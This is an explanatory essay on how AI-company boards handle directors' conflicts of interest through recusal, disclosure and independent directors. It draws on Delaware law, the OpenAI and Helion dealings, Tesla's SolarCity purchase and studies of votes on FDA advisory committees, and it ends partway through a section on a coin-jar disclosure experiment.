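# Can AI-company boards manage conflicts of interest through recusal, disclosure and independent directors?

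## Which conflicts do AI-company directors face, and what are the standard tools?

A person has a conflict of interest when they must decide for others but have an interest or loyalty that could bias the decision. Company directors often have such conflicts, because people with the experience to sit on a board tend to own shares, run other businesses or invest in them. Corporate law and stock-exchange rules offer three standard tools. A director with a conflict can step aside (recusal), the director can tell others about it (disclosure), and people without ties to the company can make the decision (independent directors).

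The companies that build the most capable AI systems rely on the same tools. But their boards decide some matters that affect people far beyond the company, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release. Two of the leading firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also adopted a legal form that binds them to a public purpose as well as to profit. Lawmakers and judges shaped the tools mainly for deals in which a director might gain at the company's expense, and had much less reason to consider cases in which the company gains at everybody else's expense.

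### What a board does, and for whom

Most leading AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, a US state whose corporation law much of American business uses. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a start-up's board hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-term choices such as a sale of the company.

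Directors act as a group. Unless the charter or bylaws set other numbers, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three votes can therefore bind the company if only four directors attend. The board may delegate most of its powers to a committee. Directors may also rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. This is hard to avoid in a technical business, and it means that much of what the board knows comes from managers.

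Directors' two main duties are the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own. What loyalty requires in practice depends on the organisation's purpose, which varies with its legal form.

Directors of an ordinary corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this limit with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of the company's worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if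 they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Delaware applies its usual board rules to nonprofits, with any members taking the place of stockholders, unless the charter provides otherwise. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board oversaw a for-profit business. Fan and Nguyen blame this structure for the friction that culminated in the board firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstating him within days.

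A public benefit corporation (PBC) mixes the two. It is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI is also a PBC.

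The duty to balance is hard to enforce. Members of the public cannot sue over it, because directors of a PBC owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any listed company worth more than $100 million, so a large investor in a listed AI company would easily meet it. The court would then apply a lenient standard, under which a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

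The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, issued the first ruling on these duties on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors selling control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The judge held that PBC directors must keep balancing all three interests even in such a sale. A PBC board in the position of Gadinis's Twitter directors would therefore have had legal room to weigh the public's interest against the price.

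This discretion also leaves room for error, because public benefit, unlike profit, is usually hard to put a number on. Experts cited by ABC News point out that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own contribution to society. The public-benefit form permits directors to put safety first but doesn't ensure that they will want to, which is why their interests matter so much.

### Three kinds of conflict

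The most familiar conflict is a director's personal stake in a deal. Pay is the most common example, since a chief executive who sits on the board has an interest in a generous contract. Anthropic's registration statement describes a less common case, in which the company was to issue a single special share, just before its public offering, to an entity whose members are its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are also directors, so they have a personal interest in a share issued by the company they oversee. The share brings them no money, but it gives the founders voting power that other stockholders do not get.

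A director may instead have a tie to another organisation, such as a customer, supplier, investor or rival. For example, Anthropic has announced that its board includes Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. If Novartis negotiated a large contract for Anthropic's models, he would owe loyalty to both the buyer and the seller. He would face the same difficulty if Anthropic began to develop its own medicines. These conflicts would exist even if he stood to gain no money from either decision.

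Investors routinely bring such ties. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, ask for board seats to reduce their risk. The firms also receive preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, and early investors are often paid ahead of others. A partner in such a firm who joins a start-up's board answers to both the company and the people whose money the firm manages. Those two loyalties conflict when the company is sold for a disappointing price that repays the preferred shares but leaves little for employees with ordinary ones.

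The hardest conflict for an AI company arises when a director has a stake in the company's success and that success may harm others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the registration statement to mean that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without achieving this. A director who holds Anthropic shares would profit from faster development. If faster development also raised the risk to people outside the company, the director would gain from voting for it without cheating the company.

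How serious a conflict a director's shares create depends on how often profit and safety require different decisions. Anthropic's founders believe that the two are compatible, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside lawyers. The founders reason that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If that were always true, a director's financial interest would match the public interest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic itself seems to accept that owning shares could distort a judgment about safety. It gave a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to elect a majority of its directors, and it describes the arrangements as designed to insulate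 the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

One person can have all three conflicts. A venture capitalist on an AI company's board might hold a personal stake in a chip supplier, answer to a fund that has also backed a competitor, and want the company's share price to rise. That director's interest in a contract with the supplier differs from the rest of the board's, but the other directors probably want a higher share price too.

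### What the tools are meant to prevent

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from discussing and voting on a matter. It is meant to keep their private interest from influencing the decision. It works only if the remaining directors do not share that interest and know enough to decide without the absent director. Neither condition is certain to hold on a small board that depends on its founders for technical advice.

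Disclosure means telling the board, investors, regulators or the public that a conflict exists and what it consists of, so that they don't act in ignorance of it. Directors who know that a colleague owns part of a supplier can give less weight to the colleague's support for that supplier and ask for other bids. Investors who know can object, vote against the director or sell their shares. PBC law also requires the company to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit, using objectives and standards the board has chosen. The company doesn't have to publish this report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

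An independent director is not an employee and, in the board's view, has no tie to the company or its managers that would compromise the director's judgment. Independent directors are meant to keep managers from controlling the board that supervises them. Delaware law more often uses a narrower term, "disinterested", which applies to a particular deal. A retired judge on an AI company's board may be independent but still have an interest in the company's contract with her son's firm. For large conflicted deals, a board often forms a special committee of independent directors with power to negotiate or decide in place of the full board.

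### One deal under two tests

These tools matter legally mostly because they affect how a court will later treat a decision. Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Courts defer in this way because judges have no special skill at running companies, and because a board that feared a lawsuit after every failed venture would take few risks.

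A breach of loyalty removes the reason for courts to trust directors' judgment. Where conflicted directors have controlled or corrupted a decision, courts have traditionally applied the entire fairness standard, which requires the defendants to show that both the process and the price were fair. This burden matters a good deal in practice because under the business judgment rule, the stockholder must first find a flaw serious enough to get the case started.

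Section 144 of the Delaware corporation law sets out how boards can protect deals with their own members from legal challenge. Under older judge-made law, a stockholder could have a deal set aside merely because a director had an interest in it. *Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020) argues that the legislature adopted section 144 only to end that automatic rule. Directors who complied with it could still face a claim that they had breached their duties, and compliance did not automatically bring the protection of the business judgment rule (JD Supra, *Delaware Chancery Court Clarifies That Section 144 Compliance Will Not Automatically Bestow*). Amendments in March 2025 expanded the section's protection, so a deal that qualifies can no longer lead to damages or a court order against a director because of the conflict (Goodwin, *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity*,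 2025).

There are three ways to qualify, apart from separate rules for deals with a controlling stockholder:

- The board or a committee knows the material facts about the director's interest and about the deal, and a majority of its disinterested members approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

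In an invented example, Larkfield AI is an ordinary Delaware corporation with seven directors. One director, Ana Ruiz, owns 30% of Calder, which runs data centres. Calder offers Larkfield four years of computing power for $400 million. Two other suppliers would charge about $340 million but would start six months later. If the earlier start is worth nothing to Larkfield, it overpays Calder by about $60 million, and Ruiz's stake in effect gives her about $18 million of that.

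In one version Ruiz does not mention her stake. She recommends Calder, nobody asks for other bids, and the board approves the contract by four votes to three, with Ruiz in the majority. A stockholder finds out and sues. The board's approval gives no protection, because the other directors did not know the material facts. The vote also fell short, because protection requires a majority of the six disinterested directors, which is four, and only three of them voted yes. The stockholders never voted, so the defendants have to prove that the contract was fair. The court will ask who proposed the deal, what the board knew and whether anyone tested the price, and Ruiz has a poor answer to each question. She can argue that the early start was worth $60 million, and she may be right, but the judge will know that she did not disclose her stake. If she loses, the court can undo the contract or make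 her pay. The three colleagues who voted with her without knowing about her stake are safer, since Delaware charters commonly free directors from damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty.

In the other version, Ruiz tells all six colleagues about the 30% and her part in bringing the offer, then leaves the meeting. The six obtain the rival bids, ask the engineers what half a year of extra computing is worth, and approve the contract by four votes to two, still at $400 million. A stockholder who sues must then show that Ruiz held back something important, that one of the four had a material tie to her, or that the four acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. If the stockholder can't, the case ends without a judge deciding whether $400 million was a good price.

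Larkfield pays the same premium in both cases, and the only legal difference is who judges whether it was worth paying. This arrangement is sensible if the six directors were really free to refuse, but it protects a bad contract if they were deferring to Ruiz out of friendship or habit.

Section 144 does not require Ruiz to leave the room. She may count towards the quorum, take part in the discussion and vote, and the protection still applies as long as four of the six disinterested directors approve. Recusal is prudent, and a company's own policy may require it, but the essential steps in this part of Delaware law are disclosure and approval by a disinterested majority. If four of the seven directors own stakes in Calder, the board must instead send the contract to a committee of at least two directors whom it has found to be disinterested.

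*Drakes Landing* was a similar real case at a PBC. The company needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two of its people on the board. The board formed an independent special committee to negotiate. The resulting loan was convertible into shares, which would raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders objected that the committee had not properly checked whether better terms were available elsewhere. Simmerman and colleagues report that the judge dismissed the claims under the PBC standard, because the stockholders had challenged only the financial side of a decision that required the board to balance financial and other interests. The judge also suggested that section 144 would probably have led to the same result. Simmerman and colleagues, who work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also represents Anthropic, welcome the flexibility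 that the ruling gives boards. Stockholders might not welcome it as much, nor might members of the public who hoped that courts would police how boards balance these interests.

### How stock exchanges define independence

Stock exchanges require companies to have independent directors, but Delaware does not. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires a majority of independent directors on the board and only independent directors on the committees that handle audits, pay and nominations. Nasdaq also generally requires an independent majority, according to Latham & Watkins' *Independence Day*. Both exchanges exempt a "controlled company" from the majority rule. The NYSE defines this as a company in which a person, a group or another company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic, which applied to list on Nasdaq, describes itself as a controlled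 company in its registration statement.

At the NYSE the board itself must find that a director has no material relationship with the company. Some facts rule that finding out. A director is not independent if, within the last three years, he or she:

- worked for the company, or had a close relative among its executives;
- received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from board fees and certain pensions, or had a close relative who did;
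- served as an executive of another firm while one of the company's current executives sat on that firm's pay committee.

A similar bar applies to people with recent ties to the company's auditor. A director also fails the test if, in any of the last three fiscal years, his or her current employer did business with the company worth more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. For Anthropic director Narasimhan, the 2% would be of Novartis's revenue, so the drug company could buy a great deal from Anthropic before an NYSE-style test disqualified him. Nasdaq words its definition differently, but it also excludes executives and employees and leaves the board to judge other relationships.

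All of these tests cover ties to the company and its managers, but none measures how much a director would gain from a rise in the share price. The NYSE explains in its commentary that "the concern is independence from management", so it does not treat even a large shareholding, by itself, as a bar to independence. Nasdaq takes the same position. This reasoning is sound for the problem the exchanges had in mind, which was managers who overpay themselves or hide bad news from the owners. A director who owns a lot of the company's stock has a strong reason to catch such managers.

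The exchanges' definition of independence gives odd results when the concern is harm to outsiders. A computer scientist whom an AI company paid $130,000 last year for advice on safety testing cannot be an independent director, but an investor with $5 billion of the company's shares can be, as long as the board finds no other material tie. Delaware law relies on this definition, since section 144 presumes that a listed company's director who meets it is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. Delaware's own rules also discount gains that directors share with other stockholders. Section 144 excludes from a "material interest" any benefit that goes to the corporation or its stockholders generally. The PBC statute adds that a director's shares do not alone create a conflict when the board balances profit against the public benefit, unless they would do so in an ordinary corporation.

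## Does recusal keep a conflicted person from shaping the decision?

People often influence a company's decisions before the board meets, by proposing a deal, choosing the options to compare or letting colleagues know what they want. A recusal that begins at the board meeting does not undo that earlier influence, so the effect of recusal depends heavily on when it starts.

### The steps of a sound recusal

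Before a conflicted person can be recused, someone has to notice the interest. Companies commonly ask directors and senior managers to list their investments, outside jobs and board seats, along with those of close relatives, and the company's lawyers compare the list with each proposed deal. In the invented case of Larkfield AI, the lawyers would find Ana Ruiz's 30% stake in Calder as soon as Calder's name appeared in a draft contract. This check fails if the list is incomplete or out of date, which is more likely when a person has invested in hundreds of startups or invests through a family fund. It also misses interests that don't exist yet, such as a job a supplier might offer a director next year.

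Someone other than the conflicted person, often the company's top lawyer or the board's audit committee, must then decide whether the interest calls for recusal, and from what. A lawyer who reports to the chief executive is badly placed to tell the chief executive to stay out of a deal. The ruling can also be too narrow. If Larkfield's committee bars Ruiz from the Calder contract but lets her advise on how soon the company needs more computing power, she can argue for an early start date that only Calder can meet.

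The conflicted person should leave the discussion as well as the vote, because colleagues may be reluctant to criticise a deal in front of someone who hopes to profit from it. Leaving achieves much less if that person proposed the deal. By the time Ruiz leaves, she may have chosen the supplier, described the need and persuaded a colleague or two. The others may then consider only whether to accept Calder's offer, when they should be asking what to buy and from whom. A careful board would have someone else establish whether the company needs the deal, then seek other bids.

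The board should also keep Larkfield's negotiation papers from Ruiz, since Calder would benefit from knowing the most that Larkfield would pay. She should not discuss the contract with the employees working on it either. This separation is hardest to arrange for a chief executive, who can influence subordinates without speaking to them because they depend on him for pay and promotion and may already know what he wants. The board can have the negotiating team report to an independent director, or hire outside advisers, but the employees will still work for the chief executive after the deal.

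The minutes should record who left, when they left, and what part they had already played in the decision, so that a later board or a court can check what happened. However, minutes usually cover only meetings, not phone calls or conversations in corridors. People who expect a lawsuit may also put less in writing, which weakens the record in the cases where it matters most.

### Sam Altman's outside investments

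OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is also one of its directors. In May 2026 he held no direct shares in OpenAI but had stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with it, according to a court document described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). Elon Musk's lawyer produced the document at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Altman's largest holding was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which aims to build the first nuclear fusion power plant. He also had $633 million in the financial software company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops drugs against ageing.

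Some of these conflicts are likely to matter much more than others. OpenAI made a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, a small part of a fortune that Forbes puts at $4 billion. His stake in Helion, by contrast, makes up a large part of that fortune. Most chief executives who own part of a supplier also own shares in the company they run, so they lose money if their company overpays the supplier. Altman did not have this reason to avoid overpaying, at least not through direct shares.

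Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, invested $375 million in it in 2021 and owns about a third of it, as GeekWire reported from the trial. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed their first agreement on future power supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

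In April 2026, Berber Jin and Kate Clark reported a much larger proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*. Altman had proposed, they wrote, that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. That was more than six times Helion's previous valuation. If Altman kept all his shares, his stake would have risen on paper from about $1.7 billion to roughly $10 billion, while OpenAI would have received less than 2% of Helion. House Oversight Committee (2026) quotes the article in a letter that asks Altman for OpenAI's conflict policies.

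Helion needed the investment because it was running low on cash and had fallen behind on commitments to show a breakthrough in generating energy, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the *Journal*'s findings. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal chat channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

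Altman recused himself in the sense that he took no part in the formal decision on Helion. But he had made the proposal, and the employees assessing it knew that their chief executive wanted it and would gain from it. Their silence in the channel may have kept some of the doubts from the people who would decide. Staff can hold back even when the person who has stepped aside puts no pressure on them.

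OpenAI nevertheless declined to invest in Helion, which is the best evidence that its recusal worked. The people who remained showed they could refuse their chief executive by turning down a deal that would have made him billions of dollars richer on paper. OpenAI had set up an audit committee and stricter conflict policies after Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, but it had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the directors judged Helion a poor investment or whether the conflict had become too embarrassing.

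OpenAI made a second agreement with Helion that gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion has not yet sold any electricity, but it cited the contract when it approached investors. Helion (2026) announced in June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and OpenAI was not among the investors it named. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth roughly $4.5 billion. Some of the increase in the stake's value may come from OpenAI's contract, so Altman could benefit from an agreement even if he took no part in negotiating it.

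Altman said at the trial that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could still suggest a deal, recommend Helion, the fusion company he chaired, and describe what OpenAI needed. He also said that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and he did that work while chairing Helion. Even if he had never mentioned Helion, his forecasts of OpenAI's electricity needs would have affected whether a fusion contract looked sensible.

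The board gave Altman an even larger role in a deal to use content from Reddit, a discussion site. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, and OpenAI signed the deal that May. He testified that the board had asked him to join the talks because he knew most about the matter, and that it kept final approval for itself. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", although recusal normally means staying out of the talks. The board may have had good reason to want him there, since the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action. But directors who only approve the final terms cannot know whether another negotiator would have got better ones.

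Recusal inside OpenAI also can't limit what Altman says to other companies. Business Today reports that he asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. The OpenAI investment gave SoftBank an obvious reason to listen to Altman's recommendation, though it may simply have liked Helion.

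Quartz reported in 2024 that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments. But some of Altman's interests would be hard for any board to track. In the summer of 2025 he proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through the family's investment office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman recuses himself, the most senior person left may therefore share some of his interest.

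### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

Tesla bought the solar panel company SolarCity in 2016 for shares worth about $2.6 billion. Musk owned about 22% of each company and chaired both boards, and two of his cousins had founded SolarCity. SolarCity was short of cash, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds. Tesla stockholders sued, claiming that Musk had pushed Tesla into rescuing his and his family's investment.

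Much more is known about Musk's recusal than about Altman's because Musk's case went to trial. The ruling in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Slights, 2022) found that Musk stayed out of some board discussions of the purchase but took an active part in others. He also talked with SolarCity and with Tesla's financial adviser without the board's knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Defeats Investors’ Claims SolarCity Deal Was Flawed* adds that he lined up lawyers for the deal and oversaw the checks on SolarCity's business. Section 144 does not require a conflicted director to withdraw, but the judge said Delaware law obliged Musk to step away because he had interests on both sides.

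A complete recusal by Musk would not have solved the problem, because most of the other directors also had ties to him or SolarCity. The stockholders argued that six of Tesla's seven directors, including Musk, had conflicts. Antonio Gracias, who sat on both companies' boards, did not vote and missed some discussions. Musk's brother Kimbal took part in the discussions and the vote, although he owned SolarCity shares and had borrowed against them. Another director, Brad Buss, had been SolarCity's finance chief until early that year and owed about 45% of his wealth to his connection with Musk and Musk's companies. The board chose not to form a special committee, but it made the purchase conditional on a vote of Tesla's disinterested stockholders, who approved it.

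Slights applied the entire fairness standard without deciding whether Musk controlled Tesla or whether most of the board had conflicts. He found that Musk had been "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be". But he ruled for Musk because the board had examined the purchase seriously, without obstruction from Musk, and SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla paid. The stockholders had sought more than $13 billion (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023, *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*). They appealed, but in June 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the deal was fair "despite certain process flaws", as A&O Shearman quotes the decision.

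In the courts' judgment, then, Musk's incomplete recusal did not cost Tesla's stockholders money. It may still have affected the board's decision. Slights described Musk as the catalyst for the purchase, and without his involvement the board might have bought a different solar company, or none. The courts did not need to decide what the board would have done, because price matters most under entire fairness. A director who arranges a deal at a fair price, even improperly, has not diverted money from the stockholders to himself.

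That reasoning would help little with a decision about safety. The judge could compare what Tesla paid with expert estimates of SolarCity's value. If a conflicted chief executive helped persuade a board to release a dangerous model, a court would have no market price to compare with the risk to the public. The quality of the process would matter more because the result would be harder to check.

The flawed process also had consequences for the people involved. Goodwin's *Delaware Chancery Court Reemphasizes Importance of Properly Handling Board Conflicts* (2022) notes that the judge repeatedly criticised the board, especially Musk, for mishandling the conflicts. The other directors settled before the trial, and Musk was still defending the purchase in court nearly seven years after it was announced. However, Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely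 Fair”* interprets the appeal ruling as accepting that a board can have legitimate reasons to forgo the strongest protections. Directors could conclude that a poor recusal is risky, but that a court can still uphold the deal if they can defend the price.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

Court cases cannot show how often conflicts change votes, because stockholders sue over only a few deals. Researchers have better data on the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. Many members have worked for drug companies. They disclose their conflicts and vote on the record, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without conflicts.

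*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, and 28% of all voters disclosed one, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Some kinds of conflict were weakly linked to votes in favour of a drug. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would have reduced support for the drug in most meetings, but would not have changed the majority in any of them.

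This result suggests that recusal would have made little difference, but it may understate the influence of conflicted members. The recount removed their votes but not the effect of what they said during the meeting. If a specialist with ties to the manufacturer persuaded two colleagues to support the drug, those two votes still counted as unconflicted. Only a comparison with meetings the specialist didn't attend could measure that effect.

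In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 voting members over a longer period, 1997 to 2011, and separated the types of tie. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting yes, these figures would imply chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the manufacturer and its competitors showed no such bias.

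These figures suggest that a close tie to one company is a stronger warning sign than several smaller ties. They don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already admire their products. Altman's one-third stake in Helion is closer to a close tie of this kind than his interest in Cerebras, which is a much weaker tie.

A more recent investigation for *Science*, *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), examined payments to 107 doctors who had voted on drugs that the FDA later approved. After the votes, 40 of them received more than $10,000 from the manufacturers or their competitors. Recusal rules could not have covered these payments because they came after the vote, but a ban on accepting such money for some years afterward might discourage them.

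Recusal is probably both more important and harder to achieve on a company board than on a drug panel. Panel members are outsiders who meet for a day or two, and none of them sets the others' pay. A board is usually smaller, so each vote counts for more, and its chief executive supplies much of the information the other directors rely on. The finding that no drug panel's majority would have changed is therefore weak grounds for letting a conflicted chief executive vote.

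### What the board loses

People with conflicts of interest are often the ones who know most. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, reported to the FDA in 2007 that advisers with greater expertise were more likely to have needed a waiver for a financial conflict. Drug companies and the regulator both want advice from leading specialists. AI companies have a similar difficulty because many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

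Keeping conflicted parties strictly apart can also hinder projects that everyone involved wants to succeed. Before Tesla bought SolarCity, the two companies tried to switch an island in American Samoa from diesel generators to solar power. According to Slights, the precautions that came with dealings between related companies made it very difficult for their engineers to cooperate, and the project failed. Musk's side cited this experience to argue for a merger.

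A board can use some of a conflicted director's expertise without letting that director influence the decision. The director can answer written questions before leaving, and the remaining directors can check the answers with an adviser who has no stake in the deal. In the Reddit talks, for example, OpenAI's board could have had Altman brief another negotiator. This approach takes longer and may lose some of what the director knows. It works less well when few people can make the necessary judgment, as may happen when a board must decide within days whether a model is dangerous and only a few insiders have studied it.

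### Selling the stake or leaving the post

Recusal suits conflicts that rarely come up. A director who sits out one contract a year is still useful, but a chief executive who must sit out every discussion of a major supplier can't do part of the job. If a conflict keeps coming up, the person can instead sell the investment that causes it or give up one of the conflicting posts.

Selling removes the financial interest completely, so nobody has to decide which meetings are affected. It is also the most expensive choice for the owner, who may owe tax on the gain and give up any future profit. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly. Altman has pledged some of his start-up shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which could make selling them more complicated. The timing of a sale also matters. Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, but OpenAI had made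 its deal with Reddit more than a year earlier. Selling also doesn't remove personal loyalties, such as Altman's friendship with Helion's founders.

Leaving an outside board is easier but removes less of the conflict. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, calling it untenable to hold both roles, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He had stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear power company, in April 2025 for a similar reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Leaving Helion's board ended his legal duty to put Helion's interests first, but he kept his shares. He said he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of them, in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*.

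Others have left the AI company instead. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with AI companies that his firm, Greylock, had backed. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, a competitor. His exit fully resolved the conflict, but OpenAI lost an experienced director. By the time the board dismissed Altman that November, two other directors had also left and only six members remained.

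Recusal from voting would not have addressed Microsoft's conflict of interest at OpenAI, which had more to do with access to information than with votes. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, supplies it with computing power and competes with it for customers. After Altman's return, Microsoft received an observer seat, which let its representative attend board meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary. Microsoft lost its access to board meetings but kept its investment and contracts, and with them most of its influence.

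Two of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) stepped down over conflicts of interest that did not involve shares. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to prevent conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he led. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, where he would have had to assess companies such as Anthropic. Recusal would hardly have been practical for either, because so much of the trust's work overlapped with their other jobs. But they were also the trustees with the most expertise in AI safety. The three who remained ran organisations working on global health, poverty and charitable projects. Neither empty seat had been filled by the end of May 2024.

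## Does disclosing a conflict reduce its effect?

Recusal depends on disclosure, because directors who don't know about a colleague's interest have no reason to ask that colleague to leave. Companies also use disclosure alone, letting a conflicted person stay involved once the others know. This takes little effort and keeps the person's expertise available. How well it works depends on what the others can do with the information and whether the conflicted person behaves differently after disclosing it.

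### Telling the board, the investors or the public

The board can change or refuse a deal before the company signs it. If Ana Ruiz mentions her stake in Calder only on a form that goes to Larkfield AI's lawyers, the other directors lose the chance to do so in response to her conflict.

Investors in a listed company often learn about such a deal from a filing, months after the company signed it. By then they can't cancel the contract, though the company may avoid a bad deal if it expects them to react badly. In a private company, a fund that has invested a billion dollars can usually negotiate for much more information than an employee with stock options will get.

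Members of the public can do the least about a conflict, and publishing it helps them mainly by informing journalists, regulators and legislators. Customers and employees can also leave, though few are likely to do so over a supply contract.

In his dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain sets three conditions for disclosure to work. Recipients must be able to judge how far the conflict has affected what they were told. They must be able to correct for that influence. And they must correct any harm that the disclosure itself causes. The first condition is hard to meet at Larkfield, where Ruiz's colleagues may know that she owns 30% of Calder without knowing whether her enthusiasm for its early start date is honest, exaggerated or sincere but mistaken.

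### Valuing jars of coins

The best-known experiment on the subject is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In it, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either guessers or advisers. Guessers estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser. The students did not know who their partners were, and the researchers reassigned the advice at random in every round.

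The jars were worth $18.16 on average. A guesser could earn $5 for coming within 50 cents of a jar's true value, and less for larger errors, down to nothing for an error of more than $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their guessers to be right. The other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, from $1 for a guess 50 cents too high to $5.50 for one more than $5 too high. Only some of these advisers' guessers saw a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser earned money.

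| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
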